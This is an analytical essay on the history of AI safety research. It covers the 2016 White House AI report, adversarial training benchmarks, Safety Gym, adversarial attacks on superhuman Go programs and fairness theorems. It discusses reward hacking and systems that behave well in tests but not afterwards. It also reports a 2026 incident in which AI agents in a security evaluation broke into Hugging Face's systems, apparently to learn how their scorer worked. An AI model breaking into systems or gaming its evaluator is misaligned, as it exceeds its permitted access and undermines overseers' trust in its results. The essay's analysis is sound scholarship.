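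Bostrom, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, recommended four "shovel ready" research topics for addressing long-term concerns, in a passage reprinted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking, have the same names in "Concrete Problems". The others are value learning, which means inferring what people want even when they aren't perfectly rational, and interruptibility, which means removing a system's incentive to resist human interference. Amodei and colleagues had mentioned the issue of interruptibility only in a parenthesis. The Future of Life Institute asked for more funding for the agendas of both MIRI and Amodei's group.

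These submissions complicate the accusation about the label. In July 2016, X, a product developer, and Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, both asked the government to care about scalable oversight, though for different reasons. Bostrom gave no sign that he thought anyone had taken his subject's name. An official who read both submissions could reasonably have concluded that X and Bostrom wanted the same research. Whether that conclusion would have been mistaken depends on whether work on X's version of the problem would lead to Bostrom's solution.

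Other submissions dismissed the long-term worry outright. The US Chamber of Commerce claimed that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton complained that unlikely "killer robots" were drowning out more legitimate ethical concerns, such as racial bias in software that predicts reoffending. Nate Soares, MIRI's director, had answered the Chamber's point in his own submission. As MIRI quotes him, researchers feared systems that would pursue their programmed goals "all too well" when those goals didn't match the intended ones, and their worries had little to do with machines that wake up and rebel.

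### The argument for treating both cases alike

The report came out on 12 October as the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council coordinates science policy across the federal government, and Felten co-chaired the subcommittee that wrote the report. Its authors discussed superintelligence on a single page near the front, and their reasoning there has several steps:

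1. General AI, or AGI, is at least decades away.
2. Machines might then improve themselves until they escape human control, but such an explosion is far from certain, and their intelligence might instead continue to rise gradually.
3. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears are justified.
4. The best way to build the capacity to deal with long-term risks is to attack the milder risks already present in security, privacy and safety, while also investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.
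5. Superintelligence therefore deserves some attention but should not be "the main driver of public policy for AI".

This is a reasonable way to make decisions under uncertainty. If two people disagree about whether a flood is coming but would both repair the same wall this year, they can repair it without agreeing about the flood. The fourth step also resembles what Amodei told the workshop in June, although the council didn't credit him.

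The letter introducing the report described general AI as "very unlikely" within 20 years, but the report contains grounds for less confidence. One footnote gives a range of expert forecasts that begins in 2030. Another cites a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. The main text mentions a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought general AI at least 50% likely by 2040. Since the forecast might be wrong, the council recommended that officials watch for milestones, such as a robot that could do all routine housework as well as a person, and that companies warn the government when one was near. It recognised that competition might make companies more secretive and monitoring harder. Barack Obama also assumed there would be warning when he said in an interview with *Wired* that autumn that future generations would be able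 to see general intelligence coming "and figure it out". This approach works only if the warning comes early enough for people to do the research they need.

Practice on present risks must also teach lessons that carry over to later ones. Some probably would, since a government that has learned to investigate crashes and employ technical experts is better prepared for almost any machine. Others might not. The council reported Moore's view that the most effective way to prevent unintended outcomes was to list many bad ones and test for each. Such testing might have caught the "gorilla" labels from Google's photo system, another of the report's examples. It would be a poor defence against a system whose goals led it to behave well during tests and differently afterwards. Andrew Critch of MIRI had warned in his submission against approaching superintelligent machines by trial and error.

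The argument also fails if preparing for catastrophe requires something the government would otherwise avoid. The clearest candidate is slowing AI progress. The council wanted the government to spend more on AI research than the roughly $1.1 billion it had spent on unclassified work in 2015, and it quoted the president's chief economist, Jason Furman, whose biggest worry about AI was that there wasn't enough of it. Someone who thinks faster progress leaves less time to solve alignment would recommend a different budget if they were preparing for catastrophe.

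In 2016, however, even the people most worried about superintelligence weren't asking for a slowdown. Soares recommended "against broad regulatory interventions", and the council reported that respondents in general did too. The attendee in Pittsburgh advised others with long-term concerns to make clear that they didn't want research funds cut. The two sides gave the government similar advice on the question where they seemed most likely to differ, so the same-policies argument is stronger as an account of that year than as a general rule.

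The report differed more from Bostrom, Soares and the Future of Life Institute over research. They wanted work on controlling very capable systems, a kind of research that companies might have little reason to pay for. The report covers this in half a sentence of the fourth step. Its recommendation on long-term research is for more basic and high-risk work on AI and does not mention control, although the council left the details of federal research to a companion plan.

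### How the report used the word "safety"

The National Science and Technology Council connected safety with AI that controls physical equipment, and fairness with AI that makes decisions about people. It considered the two technically related, because in both cases engineers try to prevent unintended behaviour and to produce evidence that they have succeeded. Its main example of a challenge in "AI safety" was moving a system from the "closed world" of the laboratory to the "open world", where things can happen that its designers didn't expect. This discussion comes more than 20 pages after the section on superintelligence. A later chapter opens by listing "the long-term challenges of AI" separately from "the specific issues relating to fairness and safety". The term is still associated with catastrophic risk in a footnote, which cites a web page about the 2015 Puerto Rico conference under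 the title "AI Safety Conference".

The report also left out the long-term side of "Concrete Problems." It quoted the paper's list of five problems almost in full, then suggested that one way to describe the overall difficulty was "how can we give intelligent machines common sense?" This description suits the robot that puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet because it doesn't know any better, but it fits reward hacking less well. A robot that covers up a mess to earn its reward may understand that its owner wanted the floor cleaned, and more common sense might only make it better at hiding things. Amodei and colleagues had claimed that their problems mattered for both present and future systems, but an official who learned of them from this report would have seen only the claim about present systems.

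### MIRI's reaction

MIRI called the result "very promising" and the recommendations about general AI "reasonable", whereas it should have been disappointed if near-term researchers had captured the government's attention at its expense. It reprinted the same-policies passage, including the sentence that superintelligence shouldn't be the main driver of policy, without objecting. It was pleased that the White House had acknowledged the discussion at all and recommended some research on longer-term capabilities, and it hoped more researchers would now join the conversation.

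MIRI may have been polite because it wanted to be heard again, and even one serious page was an improvement after the laughter in Pittsburgh. Its approval doesn't show that officials understood the alignment problem. But the approval is hard to reconcile with a simple story in which one group took a name and the other immediately felt the loss. In one sentence, MIRI told its readers that the report discussed "Concrete Problems" and cited one of MIRI's own papers on the poor record of AI predictions.

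## Did robustness research help against catastrophic risk?

The White House report assumed that dealing with present failures was the best preparation for larger ones later. According to the delivery charge, most near-term work does little to prepare for those larger failures. Robustness research is a good test of the charge because its researchers measured their progress numerically and other people kept checking the results. The critics are mostly right about methods. Neither adversarial training nor constrained reinforcement learning, the two lines of work examined below, has produced a technique that anyone could rely on to control a much more capable system. But researchers also learned that a system can be far better than people on average and still fail badly when an opponent searches for its mistakes, which is relevant to catastrophic risk.

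### How small changes fool a classifier

Adversarial examples are inputs designed to fool a model. The best known are photographs altered too slightly for a person to notice, which the model then mislabels. Researchers had described the effect in neural networks by 2013, about three years before "Concrete Problems". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that even simple models can be fooled this way.

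A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose that a positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog", and that the classifier has 1,000 inputs with weights of size 0.1, some positive and some negative. An attacker who can change each input by at most 0.01 raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the score, so all 1,000 together raise it by 1.0. An image of a dog that scored −0.5 now scores 0.5 and is classified as a cat. In general, with *n* inputs, an average weight size of *m* and a maximum change of *ε*, the score moves by *εmn*. The total effect grows with the number of inputs even though each change stays tiny, and images have many inputs.

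Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.03 in this example, because most of its effects cancel out. An engineer who tested the classifier on noisy inputs would therefore find it dependable, but someone who knew the weights could still fool it at will.

For neural networks, Goodfellow and his co-authors nudged every input value at once, each in the direction that would increase the model's error. One network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. When they trained a network of the same kind on a mixture of ordinary and altered digits, the error rate on altered digits fell to 17.9%. They thought deep networks were vulnerable because such networks behave too much like linear ones. The method has held up better than this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*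 (2019) found that networks were less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The arithmetic above is still correct for linear classifiers.

### Training against an attacker

In 2017 a group at MIT turned this kind of training into a precise objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to find

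min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is an input, *y* its correct label, *θ* the model's adjustable numbers, *L* a measure of how wrong the model is, E an average over the data, and *S* the set of changes the attacker may make. The attacker looks for the permitted change *δ* that makes *L* largest, and training then adjusts *θ* to make that worst-case *L* as small as possible on average. If training succeeded completely, no permitted change would fool the model, however much the attacker knew about it.

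Nobody has an efficient way to find the exact worst change for a large network. Mądry's group approximated it by taking many small steps in the direction that increased the error, moving back inside *S* whenever a step left it. For several images, they restarted the search 100,000 times from random points and kept finding changes about equally damaging. They conjectured that an attacker who used the same kind of information wouldn't do much better.

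On handwritten digits, their model got 98.8% right normally and 89.3% under the strongest attack that had full access to the model. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, they let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The model got 87.3% of these right normally and 45.8% under attack, which they called "still far from satisfactory". They nevertheless thought secure networks were within reach.

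The best comparable figures now come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same standard set of automated attacks on every model. In an April 2026 copy, the top CIFAR-10 model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The attacker has the same allowance of 8 as in 2017.

| Model | Correct on ordinary images | Correct under attack |
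|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Mądry's result has held up well, since the leaderboard's attacks lowered his group's reported score by less than two points. The gain of almost 30 points since then is also real. But the top model needed 300 million synthetic training images, and nobody seems to have beaten it in the two years since. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first. Bartoldson's group predicted that robustness would level off at about 90%, based on how it had improved with larger models and more data. They estimated from a small test that people would level off there too, because some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits.

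Most other defences did worse. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) complained that progress on defences had been slow and that other people quickly found faults in how most of them had been evaluated. Three defences from 2019 and 2020 score below 1% on RobustBench. A later one appeared to have taken first place with 75.28%, until an attack adapted to it lowered its score to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still calls it the most robust model, based on the higher figure.

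Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The robust models were less accurate on unaltered images, by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points depending on the test. This is relevant to Larks's suspicion that some near-term work speeds up unsafe AI. A developer who adopts adversarial training for images usually gets a product that performs worse for customers who aren't under attack. Adversarial training is therefore a poor example of safety work that speeds up AI by making it easier to sell, although it looked like a better one in 2014, when Goodfellow and colleagues found that it slightly reduced errors on unaltered images of digits.

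### Did the attacks resemble a real danger?

By 2018 some of the people who had started this research doubted that it was about security. Goodfellow co-wrote the most thorough critique, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). The group surveyed well over fifty papers on defences and found nearly the same rules in all of them. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may alter it only slightly, as measured by a simple mathematical distance. The group then looked for a real product, service or system whose attackers would have to make only undetectable changes, but found no convincing example.

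Real attackers usually have much more freedom. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to get the video past an automatic copyright filter, but can crop it or add a border because the viewers also want it to get through. A spammer writes the message from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything up to its face recognition. Many papers mentioned an attacker who imperceptibly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and his co-authors pointed out that this attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, and that the cars need to cope with missing signs anyway.

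The distance was also a poor measure of what people notice. Hardly anyone notices when a whole picture shifts sideways by one pixel, but for most pictures this is a large change by the usual distance measures. The group took Mądry's digit model, the best defence then known under the usual rules, and altered only the background of each image, leaving the digit readable. The model misclassified every altered image. The group also tested an attack that requires no knowledge of the model, drawing a line across each image at a random angle, and typically needed about six tries to cause an error.

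Goodfellow disagreed with part of this in the paper itself. His co-authors argued that a defence which causes more errors on ordinary inputs makes a system less secure, since an attacker can submit ordinary inputs until one fails. Goodfellow thought the number of errors mattered less than how easily an attacker could find and repeat them. He also defended the study of small changes as basic research that might later have implications for security.

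The strongest support for the charge that robustness research didn't deliver comes from the field's own history. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant small changes to inputs to be a toy problem that was easy to score, and had hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. Four years later, Gilmer and colleagues reported that the best solutions optimised the score directly and "seem not to generalize to other threat models". "Concrete Problems" made a similar but broader claim, that work on cleaning robots would be useful for more powerful systems. The earlier failure doesn't settle whether that claim is true, but it shows how such a claim can fail, because a clear score attracted many researchers who then got better at raising the score. The problem was still present in 2026, when *Auto-ART* described testing ten models from the leaderboard against several kinds of change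 and finding worst-case failures that a test with only one kind can miss.

Gilmer's group suggested that researchers might present such defences as contributions to machine learning rather than security. Gauthier made a very similar point that year about work labelled as safety.

None of this was about catastrophic risk, but the critique is relevant to it because Gilmer's group described adversarial examples as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. If developers train one neural network to recognise good work and then reward a second system whenever the first network approves, the second system will search for anything that wins approval, including bad work that the first mistakes for good. This is reward hacking, and it is also an adversarial attack in which the attacker is the system being trained. Nothing requires it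 to keep its changes small, and it can make millions of attempts. So robustness does matter for alignment in principle, but the relevant kind is robustness to attackers with few limits, whereas most researchers were studying attackers with very tight ones.

### Safety Gym and the cap on cost

OpenAI's Safety Gym, released in 2019, took up a different item from "Concrete Problems", safe exploration. It is a set of simulated environments in which a robot learns by trial and error to do a task, such as driving to a goal, without doing certain things that the designers have marked as unsafe. The usual way to express this is to keep two separate totals. The system tries to

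maximise E[ total reward ] subject to E[ total cost ] ≤ *d*

where E is an average over many runs and *d* is a limit that the designers choose. In one experiment, reported in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), each unsafe step cost 1, every other step cost 0, and *d* was 20. The designers could have subtracted a penalty from the reward instead, but then they would have had to decide how much reward a collision is worth. With a cap they only decide how many collisions they will accept.

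A cap on an average is a weak protection against rare disasters. A robot that behaves perfectly in nineteen runs and incurs a cost of 400 in the twentieth has an average cost of 20, and so meets the limit. In practice, systems often did worse. The paper on the 2023 experiment reported that the methods it compared with its own broke the limit in most episodes.

Outsiders also doubted that the costs captured what people mean by safety. About two years after Safety Gym's release, Mike Cook, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, told VentureBeat that it seemed to him like "maybe wishful thinking". His main objection was that designers would need a lot of rules. If they tell a self-driving car to avoid collisions, it may drive two centimetres from the next car the whole way, because no rule forbids it. They can add a rule about distance, but they don't know what unwanted behaviour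 will come next. Cook also asked at what point anyone using such a framework would conclude that a technology couldn't be made safe, and stop.

OpenAI's reply was modest. A spokesperson said that Safety Gym was meant to let researchers check whether new methods improved on old ones, that many had used it for this, and that OpenAI was no longer actively developing it. The spokesperson added that the research "may be useful in the future" where safety matters in systems that learn by trial and error. Safety Gym did fairly well as a tool for comparing algorithms. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) used a new environment built on top of it, and a group at Peking University published a later benchmark, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

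Trial and error poses a harder problem for anyone concerned with catastrophe, because it teaches a system to avoid an unsafe state by letting it enter that state. DeepMind tried to avoid this by having systems learn about unsafe states from hypothetical situations. When VentureBeat described the work, DeepMind's researchers had shown it only in fairly simple simulations.

It is hard to say how much of this research "Concrete Problems" caused. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) cites it ten years later, but also cites a 2017 method for learning under constraints and a 1999 textbook on the mathematics of constrained decisions, which is much older than the dispute about AI safety. "Concrete Problems" may have given researchers a reason to work on the subject, and it gave them a name for it, but the mathematics already existed.

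People worried about catastrophic risk contributed even less to adversarial training. Mądry and his colleagues justified their work by pointing to self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection. Most of this research would therefore probably do badly on the test Larks used in 2016, because it would have appeared without help from people worried about superintelligence. This doesn't settle whether the results were useful.

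### Would the methods work on a more capable system?

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues set a standard for such methods in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), the second of MIRI's two agendas. They wanted solutions that would still apply to systems "much more capable than the systems that exist today". They considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on a system not knowing a fact it could discover, or not thinking of some strategy.

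Taylor and her co-authors gave the example of a program that learns to play a video game, with the score as its reward. If the game has a glitch that gives away points, a weak learner may never find it and will keep playing properly, while a stronger learner finds it and stops playing as intended. Tests on the weaker learner would not have revealed the problem. For this reason, and because a capable system might hide its faults, they had very strong guarantees in mind, such as a guarantee that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period.

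Adversarial training does better by this standard in theory than in practice. The min-max objective trains the model against the worst permitted change, so it doesn't rely on the attacker's ignorance, and Mądry's group tested their models against attackers who knew everything about them. This way of thinking is more demanding than most engineers' and close to MIRI's. But the guarantee covers only the changes in *S*, and a capable attacker would look outside *S*, as Gilmer's group did with the backgrounds of the digits. Even inside *S*, the best model on CIFAR-10 still fails on about a quarter of the images, a figure based only on the attacks researchers have tried.

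The cap in Safety Gym depends on the designers marking every kind of harm as a cost. If they miss one, a more capable system is more likely to find it, just as the stronger player finds the glitch. Cook's car, two centimetres from its neighbour, is a small example. The method fails MIRI's standard more clearly than adversarial training does, because it relies from the start on the system not thinking of anything its designers overlooked.

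However, MIRI didn't use the standard to decide which research was worth doing. Taylor and colleagues considered "Concrete Problems" valuable, and one of their own eight topics was how to make a system notice that its training examples don't settle a new case. They told the old story of a network that seemed to distinguish Soviet from American tanks but had really learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. They regarded the underlying problem as the one Amodei's group had called robustness to distributional shift. They also pointed to research on adversarial machine learning for the case where the Soviets learn of the network and start disguising their tanks, though they thought applying it would take a fair bit of effort. So in 2016 MIRI regarded some robustness research as possibly part of a solution, though no robustness method has met MIRI's standard for a complete solution.

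### Superhuman players with exploitable mistakes

A defender of near-term work might hope that robustness would come by itself as systems became more capable, so the failures on small photographs wouldn't matter much. The board game Go is a good test of this because the best programs have been far stronger than any human for years.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. These opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. They won by luring it into serious blunders that ordinary opponents would never have exposed, not by playing Go well. The same approach worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help. Wang's group also attacked versions of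 KataGo that had been adversarially trained against this attack, and found that the underlying weakness remained.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three ways of defending Go programs against attack, one of which replaced the program's type of neural network with a different one. The researchers chose Go because it should be an easy case. The programs already play far above human level on average, and since every game has an opponent who is trying to win, a program shouldn't have to give up ordinary strength to become robust, the way image classifiers give up accuracy. A defended program stopped the original attack. But after the researchers trained the attacker further, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence, the attacker beat the program again with a slight variation on its old strategy.

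These results are the best evidence that robustness research produced knowledge relevant to catastrophic risk. If a program can be superhuman on average and still make blunders that an opponent can find with little effort, developers can't assume that a more capable overseer will be more dependable. This matters for any plan to have one AI system supervise another, because the supervised system might be the opponent. The finding also fits MIRI's argument about loopholes. Stuart Russell, who had argued for value alignment in 2014, was one of Wang's co-authors.

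The Go research drew directly on earlier robustness work, including adversarial training. But that work mostly helped researchers find failures, and the defences they borrowed from it kept losing.

### Language models, filters and scorers

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argued that a decade of work had brought slow progress even on toy problems such as small changes to images, and that language models made the problems less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate. It isn't obvious what would count as a small change to a conversation, or which answers count as failures. The paper warned that another decade of work might produce nothing meaningful either.

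One later use of robustness does have a plausible connection with mass harm. In 2025 and 2026, developers used filters meant to stop language models from helping people make weapons. These filters have to withstand users who deliberately disguise their requests. In the terms of Gilmer and colleagues, such a user is in the same class as the spammer, free to write anything that gets the dangerous question through. The filters are therefore much closer to the research that Gilmer's group recommended than to the research they criticised. If a filter stopped someone from building a weapon that could kill millions, robustness would have reduced catastrophic risk by preventing misuse, without making any system better aligned. The developers face a problem broadly similar to the one researchers studied in 2017, but that alone doesn't show that the developers needed the earlier work to build their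 filters.

Reward hacking, another of the five problems from 2016, has also appeared outside the laboratory. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have acted mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. This resembles the cleaning robot that covers up a mess. METR's conclusion was tentative, and an interest in the scorer doesn't prove that the agents tried to cheat it. But the incident supports Amodei's claim to Baum that such problems would become more serious as systems became more powerful.

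Judging by METR's finding, near-term work deserves much less credit for reducing these failures than for predicting them. Even the prediction wasn't unique to it. "Concrete Problems" described the failure ten years in advance, but MIRI did too that same summer, using the example of a video game glitch. Nothing in the finding suggests that adversarial training, cost caps or any other method from 2016 to 2019 made the agents less likely to game their scoring.

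## Does fairness research belong under AI safety?

Fairness research was less closely associated with the name "AI safety" than robustness research was. "Concrete Problems" did not include it among its five problems, and most fairness researchers seem not to have wanted the name. Some made the opposite complaint, that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from harms that were already happening. The best argument for including fairness is that its researchers tried to define a human value precisely and found that reasonable definitions conflict. Anyone who wants a powerful system to act on human values will face the same difficulty. But that is only one part of the alignment problem, and fairness research has little to offer on systems that resist correction.

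### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

In 2016 ProPublica, an American news organisation, examined COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program whose high-risk ratings are equally accurate for both groups cannot also have the same error rates for both.

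Her argument uses four quantities. The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group that reoffends. Precision is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the program rates low risk, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high risk. They are connected by an equation:

false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

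Under the equation, two groups with the same precision and miss rate but different base rates have different false-positive rates. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the program has a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 for both. In group A, 50% of people reoffend, compared with 30% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk (70%) | 350 | 210 |
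| Everyone rated high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 150 | 90 |
| False-positive rate | 150/500 = 0.30 | 90/700 ≈ 0.13 |

A person who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be rated high risk in group A as in group B. The designers could raise group B's false-positive rate to 0.30 to match group A's, but then 210 of group B's non-reoffenders would be rated high risk alongside its 210 reoffenders. A high-risk rating would mean a 70% chance of reoffending in group A but 50% in group B, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the groups differently.

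Chouldechova also calculated how the gap in false-positive rates affects sentences under a simple rule that gives everyone rated high risk the longer of two sentences. Among people who don't reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is the extra time in the longer sentence multiplied by that gap. If the longer sentence adds a year, non-reoffenders in group A serve about two months more on average than those in group B.

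The COMPAS data covered 6,150 defendants from one Florida county. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so changing the cutoff for "high risk" couldn't remove the conflict. The recorded rates may be biased, for instance if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, and Chouldechova discussed the problems that biased data would cause for her argument.

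Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had reached a related result for scores that are probabilities instead of high or low ratings. They wanted the scores to be calibrated, so that 40% of the people with a score of 0.4 in each group reoffend. They also wanted the average score for reoffenders to be the same in both groups, and likewise for non-reoffenders.

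A short calculation shows why scores usually can't meet all three conditions. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, *p*. If reoffenders average *x* and non-reoffenders average *y*, then *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*(1 − *x*). With a base rate of 0.5, this gives *y* = 1 − *x*. With 0.3, it gives 0.7*y* = 0.3(1 − *x*). The same *x* and *y* can satisfy both equations only if *y* is 0 and *x* is 1, which means the program predicts everyone perfectly. The only other way to meet all three conditions is for the groups to have equal base rates. Kleinberg and his co-authors proved that even coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem covers any way of producing scores, including a human judge's, so when base rates differ, a better program still can't meet the conditions unless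 it makes almost no mistakes.

### Is this a small alignment problem?

In 2014, Stuart Russell described the danger of an objective that leaves out relevant variables. COMPAS, a tool that courts use to predict reoffending, looks like a small-scale example. A court that asks only for equal precision across groups can get it, but the false-positive rates can still differ between those groups because the objective doesn't include them.

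But the fairness theorems also describe a difficulty that Russell's example lacks. Designers who forget to mention a vase can add it to the objective once they notice. With fairness, they can list every kind that anyone has asked for and still be unable to satisfy them all. Somebody has to choose among them, and the mathematics doesn't determine which choice is right. Chouldechova wrote that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Kleinberg's group declined to recommend any way of settling the conflict.

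Andrew Critch, who had warned the White House against trial and error with superintelligence, explicitly connected fairness research with catastrophic risk in 2020. He described fairness as one or more human values that serve society as a whole and are hard to encode in a form that people will broadly accept. He listed the paper by Kleinberg's group among work of high value for preventing extinction, mainly because it drew attention to such values.

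The resemblance is limited. COMPAS has no goals and no reason to hide its mistakes, so studying it can't show how to correct a system that has both. By Paul Christiano's definition, an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what a person wants. The fairness theorems are about what people should want from it. A court could choose a kind of fairness without making any progress on Christiano's problem, and even a complete solution to that problem could leave researchers unsure which kind to ask for.

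### Which side was distracting the other?

The accusation of taking the "safety" label probably does not fit fairness researchers. Chouldechova's keywords for her paper include "bias" and "fair machine learning" but not "safety". In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, an article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2024) reported that people who worked on algorithmic bias and surveillance had until recently seen themselves as belonging to entirely separate fields. He cited no survey and named no one to support this, but it fits what happened in 2016 and 2017, when the invitations came from people on the safety side, such as Amodei's group and Lee Sharkey.

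Some fairness researchers thought AI safety's focus on superintelligence was itself a problem. In the same month that "Concrete Problems" appeared, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, attacked that focus in a New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*. She wrote that warnings from people like Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences, but that this worry was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Her examples were sexism and racism built into the systems that classify people and choose which advertisements they see.

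That October, Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo extended the charge to researchers in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in *Nature* the week the White House released its report. They had helped organise the workshops behind that report. They pointed out that hospitals and courtrooms already used autonomous systems, yet nobody had an agreed way to measure the lasting effects on the people subjected to them. They wanted researchers to study, for example, whether software that predicts crime from historical records leads police to patrol marginalised neighbourhoods too heavily. They also asked why wealthy investors have a right to an explanation of financial decisions made for them, when people refused a small loan often never learn the reason.

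Crawford and Calo's complaint is almost the same as the signal charge with the subjects exchanged, since each side thought the other's subject was using up a limited supply of concern. Their complaint doesn't fit the White House report well, because the report discussed fairness at more length than superintelligence. It may have been truer of newspapers and donors. *Nature*'s editors repeated the complaint in 2023, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them.

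Unlike the signal charge, the charge of distraction has been tested directly, at least on the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter, though not every experiment asked all three questions.

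The frightening headlines made people rate AI as more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. One result in the second study pointed towards distraction, as people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and the third and largest study found no such drop.

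Hoes and Gilardi measured what people said shortly after reading a few headlines. Their results don't refute Crawford's complaint, which was partly about money and conferences, or Crawford and Calo's, which was about researchers. The article doesn't settle the signal charge either. To do that, one would want to know whether reading about biased software makes people less worried about extinction, and the article mainly analyzes the opposite effect.

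### Attempts to reconcile the camps

Several writers thought the two camps had misunderstood what they disagreed about. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum called the camps "presentists" and "futurists" and suggested that they realign around whether to develop AI for its intellectual interest or for the benefit of society. Presentists and futurists who cared about society would then be on the same side. Larks doubted anyone would take up the proposal.

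In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that people often mistakenly saw these two sets of concerns as entirely disconnected. They described near-term issues, such as privacy and algorithmic bias, as fairly well defined, and long-term issues, such as AI with broad superhuman abilities, as less certain. But they saw many connections between the two, and good reasons for researchers on either side to take the other's work seriously.

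Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and questioned the distinction itself. They found that people used "near-term" and "long-term" for at least four different things:

- *Capabilities:* whether the work is about present AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- *Impacts:* whether it is about effects on society now or far in the future.
- *Certainty:* whether the problem is well understood or speculative.
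- *Extremity:* whether the researcher gives priority to harms on a very large scale.

Whether a problem is near-term or long-term is a matter of degree, and it can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. Courts already use risk scores, so the technology is near-term. But if unfair scores entrenched inequality for generations, the effects would be long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers neglected such questions because the questions fitted neither camp, and they put most of their own work in this category.

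They also gave an example of how the two-camp picture misleads people. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, the sceptic who had praised "Concrete Problems", argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought Etzioni and Bostrom's real disagreement was about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk now, and that arguing about dates kept them from discussing it.

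Their modest recommendations are that researchers say which kind of "long-term" they mean, state the assumptions behind their priorities, and try to understand other people's. This would have cleared up some of the confusion over Sharkey's "accidents". It would do less to reduce competition for funding, since two people who understand each other perfectly may still want the same grant for different work. Some of the disagreement is also moral, because someone who believes that society should help the worst off first has a reason to choose fairness whatever the forecasts about AI.

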